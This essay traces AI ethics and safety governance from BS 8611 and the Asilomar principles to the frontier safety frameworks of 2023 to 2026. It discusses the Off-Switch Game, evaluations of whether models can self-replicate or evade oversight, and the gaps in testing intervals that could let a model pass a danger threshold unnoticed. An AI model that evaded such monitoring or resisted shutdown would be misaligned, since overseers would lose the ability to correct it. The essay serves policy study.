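The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016. It adapted a method that engineers already used for machine safety, in which a designer lists the hazards, judges how serious and likely each one is, and reduces the risk. BS 8611 extended this to "ethical hazards" such as deceiving users, invading their privacy or making them too dependent on a machine. It advised against designing robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, and advised that it should always be possible to find out who is responsible for a robot. Manufacturers could use the method immediately, but the guide did not cover AGI.

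In December 2016, the engineering association IEEE published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which had a whole chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The draft warned that adding safety to highly capable systems later might be difficult, and it recommended review boards for projects that might become dangerous. The chapter was still in the second draft a year later, but not in the full edition of March 2019. IEEE continued with practical standards, including one from 2021 on how to deal with ethical concerns while designing a system.

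The Asilomar principles covered advanced AI in the most detail. The Future of Life Institute drew them up at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. Thirteen of the 23 principles concern ethics and values, such as privacy and shared prosperity, and five concern research. The other five are about the longer term. One, "Capability Caution", states that in the absence of consensus "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Another states that systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

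That last principle was the closest any of these texts came to a rule for a particular dangerous ability. But it did not specify which measures were required, how fast an improvement had to be for them to apply, or who would check. The 90% support is also less impressive than it sounds, because the institute had chosen whom to invite. Still, the signatories included people who could have acted on the principles, such as Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

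In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and six other countries adopted principles for AI. Under these, AI systems should respect human rights, be transparent, accountable, and "robust, secure and safe", and not pose unreasonable safety risks, even under foreseeable misuse. The principles do not mention AGI. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. No other early text had the support of so many governments, which may be one reason the OECD principles were so general.

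### The centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

The university centres had more freedom to study distant dangers, because they did not need governments or companies to agree on a text.

| Centre | Purpose | Main early funding |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (2005) | To study humanity's long-term prospects, including risks from advanced AI | James Martin, a technology author, through an Oxford research school; later about £13 million from Open Philanthropy |
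| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge (2012) | To study and reduce risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation | Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind investor, then charitable grants |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge (2016) | To study the opportunities and dangers of AI, in both the short and the long term | £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust |
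| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2016) | To redirect AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial | About $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy |

Stuart Russell led the Berkeley centre. *The Off-Switch Game*, one of its early papers, examined why a robot would leave its off switch alone, a question that the European Parliament's clause did not answer. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 50% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 50% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the owner decide, an owner who knows the true value will allow the good action and press the switch to prevent the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

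If *U* is the action's uncertain value to the owner, the general result is that

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

A robot never does worse by letting a well-informed owner choose than by choosing alone, so a robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good, and it weakens if the owner makes mistakes. In this example, the robot would do better to act at once if the owner chose wrongly more than about 44% of the time. The result applies to a robot built to care about its owner's wishes and to be uncertain about them, and nobody knew how to give a real, highly capable system both properties.

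The first panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which Eric Horvitz and his wife endowed, reported in September 2016 that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. This view was calmer than the other centres' but compatible with their work, since few people there thought the threat was imminent either.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. Its AI governance programme had already become an independent organisation.

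### Legal force and later laws

| Text | Whom it bound | Did it address AGI or superintelligence? | Later law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | The Defense Department | No | None; the department reissued it as an internal order in 2023 |
| BS 8611 (2016) | Nobody | No | None directly |
| White House report (2016) | Nobody | Yes, as a distant possibility | An executive order of 2023 made some reporting by developers compulsory |
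| Commons committee report (2016) | Nobody, though ministers had to reply | Not in its recommendations | None |
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Nobody | Yes | None; California's legislature endorsed them in a resolution in 2018 |
| European Parliament resolution (2017) | Nobody, though the Commission had to give reasons if it refused | Briefly | The EU's 2024 AI Act has a rule on stopping high-risk systems |
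| China's plan (2017) | Chinese officials | As a research subject | Rules on algorithms and generated content from 2022 |
| IEEE guidance (2016–2019) | Nobody | Only in the drafts | None directly |
| OECD principles (2019) | Governments, politically but not legally | No | The AI Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's revised one |

Only Directive 3000.09 set binding rules from the day it took effect, but the Secretary of Defense could change them and outsiders could not enforce them. China's plan committed officials to goals and had the authority of the government that would later write the laws.

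Most of the links to later laws are loose. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar, which resembles the Parliament's 2017 clause. But engineers had fitted emergency stops to factory machines for decades, so the requirement probably did not depend on the resolution. The Parliament had also asked for a directive on liability. The Commission proposed one on AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, although a separate EU law of 2024 made producers liable for defective software.

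President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans and safety tests. The council had asked industry to do something similar voluntarily seven years earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

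## How widespread was the preparation, and did it change what organisations did?

What DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and the White House did is a poor guide to what other organisations were doing. In 2017 and 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, surveyed the projects that were working towards AGI. Reviews of ethics guidelines cover many more organisations, though few of those were trying to build AGI.

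### AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

The first survey, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), searched websites, journals, conference papers and the press for every active AGI project, and found 45 in 30 countries. It defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, a looser definition than OpenAI's because the AI need not outperform people. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with extra sources, including a database of start-ups and a site where programmers share code, and found 72 projects in 37 countries. It also found that at least 70 had been active in 2017, so nearly all the apparent growth came from better searching.

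The researchers sorted projects by what each had published about AGI safety. "Active" projects had dedicated work on it, "moderate" ones acknowledged the problem but had no such work, and "dismissive" ones argued that the concern was mistaken.

| Position on safety | 45 projects found in 2017 | 70 projects active in 2017, after the wider search | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
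| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No position found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The share of projects with dedicated safety work barely changed, from 23% in 2017 to 25% in 2020, during the years when organisations published most of their AI principles. The researchers could find no position on safety for more than half of the 2020 projects. When Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded the projects from the first survey, they found only two changes on safety that came from the projects themselves.

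Private or listed companies ran most of the projects, alone or with others. They were involved in 45 in 2020, compared with 15 for universities. Baum had concluded in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely to work on safety, while academic ones tended to pursue AGI for the sake of knowledge. The 2020 figures give this only weak support. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). One more such academic project would have closed the gap. Safety work varied more with projects' stated goals. Of the 20 projects that aimed only to benefit humanity, 11 (55%) were active or moderate, compared with 4 of the 11 that aimed only at knowledge (36%).

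These counts weight all projects equally, regardless of size. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some of the smallest took up less than one person's working week. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Switzerland. DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety teams, and they went on to build some of the world's most capable models. The 25% figure therefore understates how common safety work was where it mattered most, although this conclusion rests on only two laboratories.

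Fitzgerald and colleagues relied entirely on public documents, mostly in English. A project with no published position may have worked on safety privately, and this method would have missed something like DeepMind's ethics board if nobody had leaked its existence. Other projects may have published a statement about safety without acting on it, since a paragraph on a website takes little effort to write. Fitzgerald and colleagues also had to decide which projects to count. They left out most research on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless the people doing it explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. That excluded Google Brain, where some of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had worked.

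### What the ethics guidelines agreed on

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, which they gathered in a search that ended in April 2019. Most of the documents (88%) had appeared after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

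The researchers read each document and grouped its recommendations under eleven principles. Five appeared in more than half of the documents:

- transparency (73 of 84)
- justice and fairness (68)
- avoiding harm (60)
- responsibility (60)
- privacy (47)

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and organisations that used the same word often meant different things. Some wanted to hold AI itself accountable as people are, while others insisted that only humans could be responsible. Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, collecting larger and more varied data can reduce bias, but that is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data. A later review for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and again found agreement on general principles but sharp disagreement about what to do in practice.

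None of the eleven principles concerns losing control of AI. The harms the documents specified were mostly discrimination, invasion of privacy or physical injury. Jobin and colleagues did not count how many of the 84 documents discussed loss of control, but it was at least five, counting those that discuss AI that equals or surpasses people: the OpenAI Charter, the Asilomar principles, the second draft of IEEE's guidance, the 2016 White House report and the European Parliament's report on robots. The true number is probably not much higher, because a common concern would have shown up among the principles.

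In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) went further, claiming that none of the 21 major guidelines he compared discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats". This can't be right, because his sample included the Asilomar principles, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and IEEE's first draft, which has a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. The claim fits the companies' own lists of principles better. Those were often very short (Microsoft's was 75 words by his count). Only two of the 21 guidelines included any technical explanation of how to carry them out.

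A larger review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), collected 200 guidelines from 37 countries and classified the problems that had prompted each one. About 2% were mainly about long-term dangers such as misaligned AGI, 47% were about existing systems, and 52% covered both. The last group is hard to interpret, because a document could be included for mentioning lost jobs, autonomous weapons or the environment. One reviewer classified all 200 documents, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. Even so, loss of control was clearly a minority interest. Corrêa and colleagues also estimated that only about 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, were about safety, even when they counted fairness, privacy and ways of interpreting models as safety.

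### An experiment with 168 software developers

Even a vague guideline can change how people behave. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 briefly described ethical dilemmas at work. Before asking, they gave some participants the code and told them to consider it.

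The instruction made no significant difference. According to NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill still thought the code was worth keeping up to date but asked what else the profession could do to encourage ethical behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence against a large and immediate effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one. If the researchers had split the 168 people evenly and compared yes-or-no answers to one dilemma, they would have had a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference only if it was about 20 percentage points or more, for example if 50% of one group and 70% of the other refused to do something wrong. Combining the answers to all 11 dilemmas makes smaller effects easier to detect, though not very small ones. Participants may also have known the right answer already, which would have left the code little room to improve their choices.

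The experiment was also limited because people answered questions about imaginary cases, with no manager pressing them to release a product and no risk to their jobs. They read a general code once, whereas a company can train its staff for years, require reviews and dismiss people who ignore the rules. The experiment therefore shows little about measures such as Google's review process, in which a committee could refuse a project regardless of what an individual engineer thought.

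It also did not test whether a published code gives employees something to hold their employer to. In 2024, Google DeepMind employees cited the company's principles to argue that its military contracts broke its own rules. They already objected to the contracts, so the principles didn't need to change their minds.

The researchers did find that participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it themselves, according to Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample for this comparison was very small. People who care about ethics may also read more such stories, so the stories may not have caused their answers.

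*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The word "alone" matters because almost nobody expects a document to work without people who have the time and authority to apply it.

### The staff who had to apply the policies

Interviews with "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics, help to explain why good intentions often had little effect. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) found that the companies fitted ethics work into three beliefs they already held: that talented engineers are the right people to settle ethical questions, that these questions have technical solutions, such as a checklist or a software tool, and that a company can act ethically only as far as the market allows.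 An ethics owner who accepted these beliefs could get things done, but was poorly placed to argue that the company should not build a profitable product at all.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed workers who were supposed to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers described three obstacles:

- Teams organised their work around product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch was unwelcome.
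- Managers rewarded results they could measure, and a harm that never happened is difficult to measure.
- Companies reorganised their teams often, which broke up the relationships on which the ethics workers depended.

Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Ali and colleagues called the result "decoupling", a term from the study of organisations for a written policy with little connection to daily work.

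Both studies describe the work from the inside, which a survey of public documents cannot do. But the interviewees had reason to want more authority, and interviews cannot show how often they succeeded or what the companies would have done without them. The obstacles they described match events outside the studies. In 2023, for example, Microsoft dissolved an ethics team while rushing to release products based on OpenAI's models. Most of this work concerned bias, privacy and similar harms. The same obstacles would probably be worse for advanced AI, because a team can measure whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, but nobody in 2019 could measure how close a system was to escaping control.

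Complaints about vague rules have continued. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), based on a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research showing that ethical frameworks often give little practical guidance, and warns that this leaves organisations open to "ethics washing".

### The charge of ethics washing

Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used this term for a superficial display of ethics meant for the public or lawmakers. O'Brien and Lerman reported in April 2019 that he thought companies were using such displays to avoid regulation. Hagendorff argued that a company's own guidelines give legislators the impression that self-governance is enough, and that membership of the Partnership on AI served the same purpose.

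The charge combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects, and either could be true without the other. A company can be sincere and still delay a useful law by reassuring politicians, or it can publish a promise for show and later find that its staff expect it to keep the promise.

The best evidence that companies' motives were sincere comes from those that gave something up. Microsoft said it had turned down significant sales, and Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for several years. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told O'Brien and Lerman that such efforts were a positive step rather than a fig leaf, but that the test would be whether companies carried them out. He also noted that the chief executive still decides which ethical advice to follow. Google later removed its weapons pledge, which fits his caution better than his optimism.

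Neither side has much proof of what effect the principles had. Hagendorff did not identify a law that failed because companies had published principles. Corrêa and colleagues cite a count in which the number of AI-related bills passed into law each year rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, so the principles did not stop legislation. But legislators might have acted sooner or more strictly without them.

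The main reply to the charge is that voluntary rules make binding ones easier to introduce. The philosopher Elizabeth Seger, whom Corrêa and colleagues cite, defends principles as a useful starting point for discussions of regulation. Principles can also create jobs for people who learn to review AI systems and get companies used to such reviews, so that a regulator can later require what the better companies already do.

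The European Union's experience supports both sides. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, many of them from industry, to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. In April 2019 he complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry representatives had got the term removed and the list softened into "critical concerns", and he called the outcome ethics washing.

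Five years later, the EU's AI Act banned social scoring, restoring one of the red lines that the group had weakened. The Act's preamble refers to the seven principles in the group's guidelines, so the voluntary text influenced the law. The Act did not restore the red line on weapons, because it does not apply to military uses. The EU might have legislated even without the guidelines, since the Commission's president had promised legislation on AI when she took office in 2019.

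The evidence that early preparation for advanced AI had a lasting effect is strongest for staff. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, which published the first of the new safety frameworks in 2023. People from the early technical teams continued their work, and their methods stayed in use, even where their employers' promises lapsed. The ethics boards had much less lasting influence, because most either closed or never had a procedure that a regulator could copy.

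### Did the warnings cause the measures?

Many of the early measures followed the warnings of 2014 and 2015, but this does not show that the warnings caused them. DeepMind's founders demanded their ethics board before those warnings, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study grew out of a panel that Eric Horvitz helped lead in 2009. In both cases a few insiders were already worried. The public warnings may have spread the same ideas to a wider audience without prompting these people to act.

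The link is much clearer for research funding, because Elon Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute paid for the kind of research the open letter had recommended. OpenAI is also a fairly strong case, because Sam Altman and Musk discussed the danger of AI in private emails, not just in public. But they also worried that Google would develop advanced AI first, and they chose a non-profit partly because it would help them hire. Fear of losing control of AI can explain why they wanted a new laboratory, but it explains less well why they wanted one that would compete with DeepMind for the same researchers.

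Companies adopted principles for different reasons. Google published its principles in response to the staff protest over Project Maven. The protest worked partly because AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, so its effect is hard to separate from the company's interest in recruitment.

The wider boom in guidelines also came too late to be a direct response to the warnings. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, 129 appeared between 2017 and 2019, 61 of them in 2018 alone. The researchers suggest that scandals may have caused the boom. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook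 data for political advertising without people's consent. This explanation also rests on timing, but it fits the content of the guidelines, which discuss fairness, transparency and privacy at length. If fear of superintelligence had caused the boom, more of the documents would have mentioned it.

The wish to forestall regulation probably influenced some companies. Joanna Bryson, who had agreed to serve on Google's short-lived council, described a related motive when she told O'Brien and Lerman that companies like Google and Microsoft were concerned about liability and wanted to show that they had tried to build their products properly. But neither motive can explain the whole boom. Government agencies wrote almost as many of Jobin's 84 documents as companies did, and governments don't need to protect themselves from their own regulation. They may still prefer guidelines because they are quicker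 and cause less opposition than laws. Fewer than one in five of the government documents in Corrêa's collection proposed binding rules.

Why an organisation adopts a measure affects how long the measure is likely to last. Google adopted its weapons pledge when its staff had a lot of leverage, and removed it after that leverage weakened. OpenAI stayed purely non-profit only until it needed more money and a better way to recruit. People motivated by fear of advanced AI were more persistent, and many of the researchers who joined the safety teams in 2016 and 2017 were still working on the same problems a decade later.

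## How do the safety frameworks written since 2023 differ from the early measures?

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and later founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Paul Christiano also left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, ran some of the first outside tests for dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves without human help, and found that they were ineffective at this. It also worked with Anthropic on similar tests. Such tests are of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to a bad result, so ARC Evals, now an independent organisation called METR, proposed that developers decide this in advance. Anthropic credited the team with originating the idea when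 it published the first safety framework in September 2023.

### The basic design

A safety framework has four steps:

1. The developer names a danger, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious.
3. It tests its models at stated intervals, including during training, to see how close they are to the threshold.
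4. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. If they are not ready, it stops training or delays the release until they are.

Most early measures contained only the first step. The case for adding the others is that a company is in a poor position to decide how much danger is acceptable when it has just spent heavily on a model and expects a rival to release a similar one next month. If the company writes the rule earlier, outsiders can also check whether it followed the rule. Testing matters because a company with no duty to look for a dangerous ability may not find it until after release.

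### The first three frameworks

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The lowest level, AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1), includes chess programs. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine offers. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeds half the time on a list of tasks it would need to master to survive and copy itself online. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

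Two details made the ASL-3 threshold stricter than it looks. Anthropic counted any ability that further training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost, because someone who stole the model could probably train it to stop refusing dangerous requests for that amount. It also measured the danger against search engines and textbooks rather than other companies' models. It wrote that if other models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". A fixed baseline also can't drift gradually, as it could when OpenAI compared each version of GPT-2 with the one before.

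If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were not in place, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the warning was false. If it was real, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the model's files at once, and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

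OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months later, sets four levels of risk, from low to critical, for each of four dangers. OpenAI planned to score every model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The score without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. OpenAI could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

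In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the framework exceeded his expectations but was vague in several places, and that its critical thresholds seemed too high. In the autonomy category, a model became critical only once it could, for example, survive and replicate in the outside world with little instruction, or do AI research entirely by itself. By then it might be too late to apply safeguards, so safety depended heavily on OpenAI keeping its promise to forecast such abilities and act before a model had them.

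Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The framework's first version set seven "critical capability levels" and was more tentative than the other two frameworks. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test at certain intervals and to have the framework working by early 2025. If safeguards were late, the company would pause development or release, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. One critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

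| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Catastrophic misuse; autonomy and self-replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; faster AI research |
| Thresholds | Safety levels, with ASL-4 and above still to be defined | Four levels for each danger | Seven critical capability levels |
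| When to test | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough | After every sixfold rise, and every three months of further training (an aim) |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium; no further development above high | Hold development or release, or add other protocols |
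| Who decides | Management carries out the policy; the board approves changes to it | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |

Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted to count better methods as extra computing power. The testing intervals matter because a model can become dangerous between tests. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of that, or 100 units. If a test at 99 units gave no warning, the next would come after a fourfold rise, at 396 units, well short of 600. Google DeepMind also wanted a sixfold margin, but it planned to test only after a sixfold rise, so the same model could reach 594 units before its next test. OpenAI planned to test more often than either company but did not state a margin.

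These margins were rough guesses, because a model's abilities do not rise smoothly with computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

### What the companies changed later

In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the two highest levels, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one at Critical could introduce new ones. Dropping the two lower levels changed little, since OpenAI had never had to hold back a model that scored low or medium. Removing persuasion from the tracked dangers was a bigger change. The second version of the *Preparedness Framework* still requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

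Google changed its testing rules the most. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, no longer includes the fixed intervals for testing. The company runs a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has gained meaningful abilities and staff believe the gain could undermine their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It runs lighter checks after rounds of further training.

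There is a good technical reason for this change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A rule based on training compute could miss these improvements. However, Google's old rule was easier to verify. An auditor with access to the records could check whether Google had tested a model after a sixfold rise in compute, but could hardly check whether its staff had sincerely believed that a new ability did not matter.

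Google DeepMind also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. One applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The newer framework is stronger on this danger than the 2024 version, which left misaligned AI for future work.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month testing interval in its policy to six months. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The April version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is instead built on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk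 reports and outside reviews. The safety levels that organised the first policy now appear in an appendix.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports on one roadmap goal, set in February 2026, to find ways around the company's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would do so by January 2027, and it announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded. The goal was specific and had a deadline, unlike most early principles, but missing it would not have stopped Anthropic from training or releasing anything.

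### One dangerous model under the old and new rules

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help towards making a known biological weapon.

Google's 2018 principles did not require the test, so the company might not have known about the problem. If it had, its ban on weapons would probably not have applied, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general language model. The exclusion for overall harm would have applied, but it allowed Google to go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The principles would therefore have allowed Google's reviewers to refuse the release or to approve it with some restrictions.

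The OpenAI Charter committed the company to avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity, but only in connection with AGI and its deployment. A model far short of AGI can help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's directors could have cited the Charter as a reason to withhold such a model, as the company did with GPT-2, but the Charter neither required them to withhold it nor specified when releasing it would be safe.

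An advisory board could have recommended a delay, but only if the company had told it about the test. Axon's board usually met twice a year, so a decision due between meetings might never have reached it. If the company had ignored the advice, the members could have resigned and explained why.

The safety frameworks give more definite answers:

- **Anthropic's 2023 policy.** The model would be at ASL-3 if its help substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic would have to stop training until it could protect the model's files from criminals and terrorist groups. Before release, outside experts would have to spend at least dozens of hours on each kind of threat without getting seriously dangerous help. Anthropic would also need automatic detection of misuse, with records of use kept for at least 30 days.
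- **OpenAI's 2023 framework.** The answer depends on what "novice" means. If the people the model helped had taken an introductory university course in biology, the model would be high, and OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it without enough safeguards. If the model helped people with no training at all, it would be critical, and development would have to stop too until safeguards brought the score down. Under the 2025 version, a model at High likewise needs sufficient safeguards before release.
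- **Google DeepMind's 2024 framework.** This case matches a level called "Bio amateur enablement". Google DeepMind would write a response plan and hold the model back, or use other protocols, until it had suitable security and deployment safeguards.

OpenAI's 2023 rule also shows how much risk a threshold can permit. A model scored medium if it helped existing experts make a known weapon, and OpenAI could release it without reducing that risk further. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such people already have considerable expertise and a reputation in their field.

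Under Google's 2026 framework, if the expected harm was severe, the same discovery would lead to a "safety case", a structured argument that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. If the expected harm was only significant, the lower tracked level would apply and no safety case would be needed. Someone inside Google would have to approve the model's release outside the company, but development could continue if the model's files were secure enough.

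Google could also conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if another company had already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. That may be true, since withholding one model does not protect anyone from another like it. But every company can make the same argument, so each poorly protected release gives the others even less reason to protect their own models. Anthropic's 2023 rule against comparing itself with competitors was meant to avoid this.

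### The measures side by side

| | Google's principles (2018) | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Advisory boards | First safety frameworks (2023–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proposed project, product or deal | A judgement about harm, or a rival's progress towards AGI | Usually a request from the company | A test result |
| Dangers covered | Bias, privacy, weapons, surveillance and other harms | Harm from AGI, concentrated power and a race to build AGI | Mostly present harms | Catastrophic misuse and dangerous autonomy |
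| Tests | None specified | None specified | None specified | Named abilities, usually at stated intervals |
| Who decides | Google's executives | OpenAI's leaders and board | The company | The company's leaders or board |
| Publication | The principles and a few decisions | The Charter | Reports in some cases | The framework and some test results |
| Penalty | None | None | None, though members could resign | None when written; some laws now provide for fines |

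The biggest improvement is that a bad test result now starts a procedure whether or not anyone complains. In 2018, somebody at Google had to notice a problem and persuade colleagues that it mattered. The newer frameworks also cover model theft and dangers during training, which the early texts barely considered and which limits on release cannot address.

Who makes the decisions has changed much less. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and under the 2023 text the group could not delay a decision. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. The trust is similar to the independent trustees DeepMind's founders had wanted, although under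 the 2023 policy it could not veto changes.

### What the frameworks left out

None of the three frameworks limits military use. They classify dangers by what a model can do and who might misuse it, which mostly means criminals, terrorists, hostile states and careless users. An elected government that buys a model to choose targets fits none of these categories. Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind and its 2018 weapons pledge directly covered such a customer. Anthropic insisted on limits in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, but it sought them in the contract.

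The frameworks also contain no promise about who should control AGI. DeepMind's founders wanted to keep it from being controlled by one corporation, and OpenAI promised to avoid concentrating power and to help a safer rival that was ahead. The later frameworks cover the dangers of a model rather than who owns it. For example, Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for a model that can do all the work of any of the company's AI research teams. It recommends very strong security at that point, but does not discuss what Google might do with such an advantage.

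The scope is narrower partly because no laboratory test can show whether a company has too much power, and a framework that covered everything would be as general as the documents it replaced. Anthropic wrote that its policy was meant to complement its work on bias, misinformation and privacy. A company can also deal with ownership and military customers elsewhere, as OpenAI does in its agreements with the attorneys general. But a company could follow its safety framework perfectly and still sell its models for autonomous weapons or use AGI to dominate an economy, so these frameworks are not a complete account of a company's duties.

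The frameworks kept some of the early ideas, including the Asilomar principles' call for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind turned this concern into thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic wrote a test for self-copying. These thresholds are debatable, but researchers can try to measure whether a model has reached them.

### From the Seoul commitments to law

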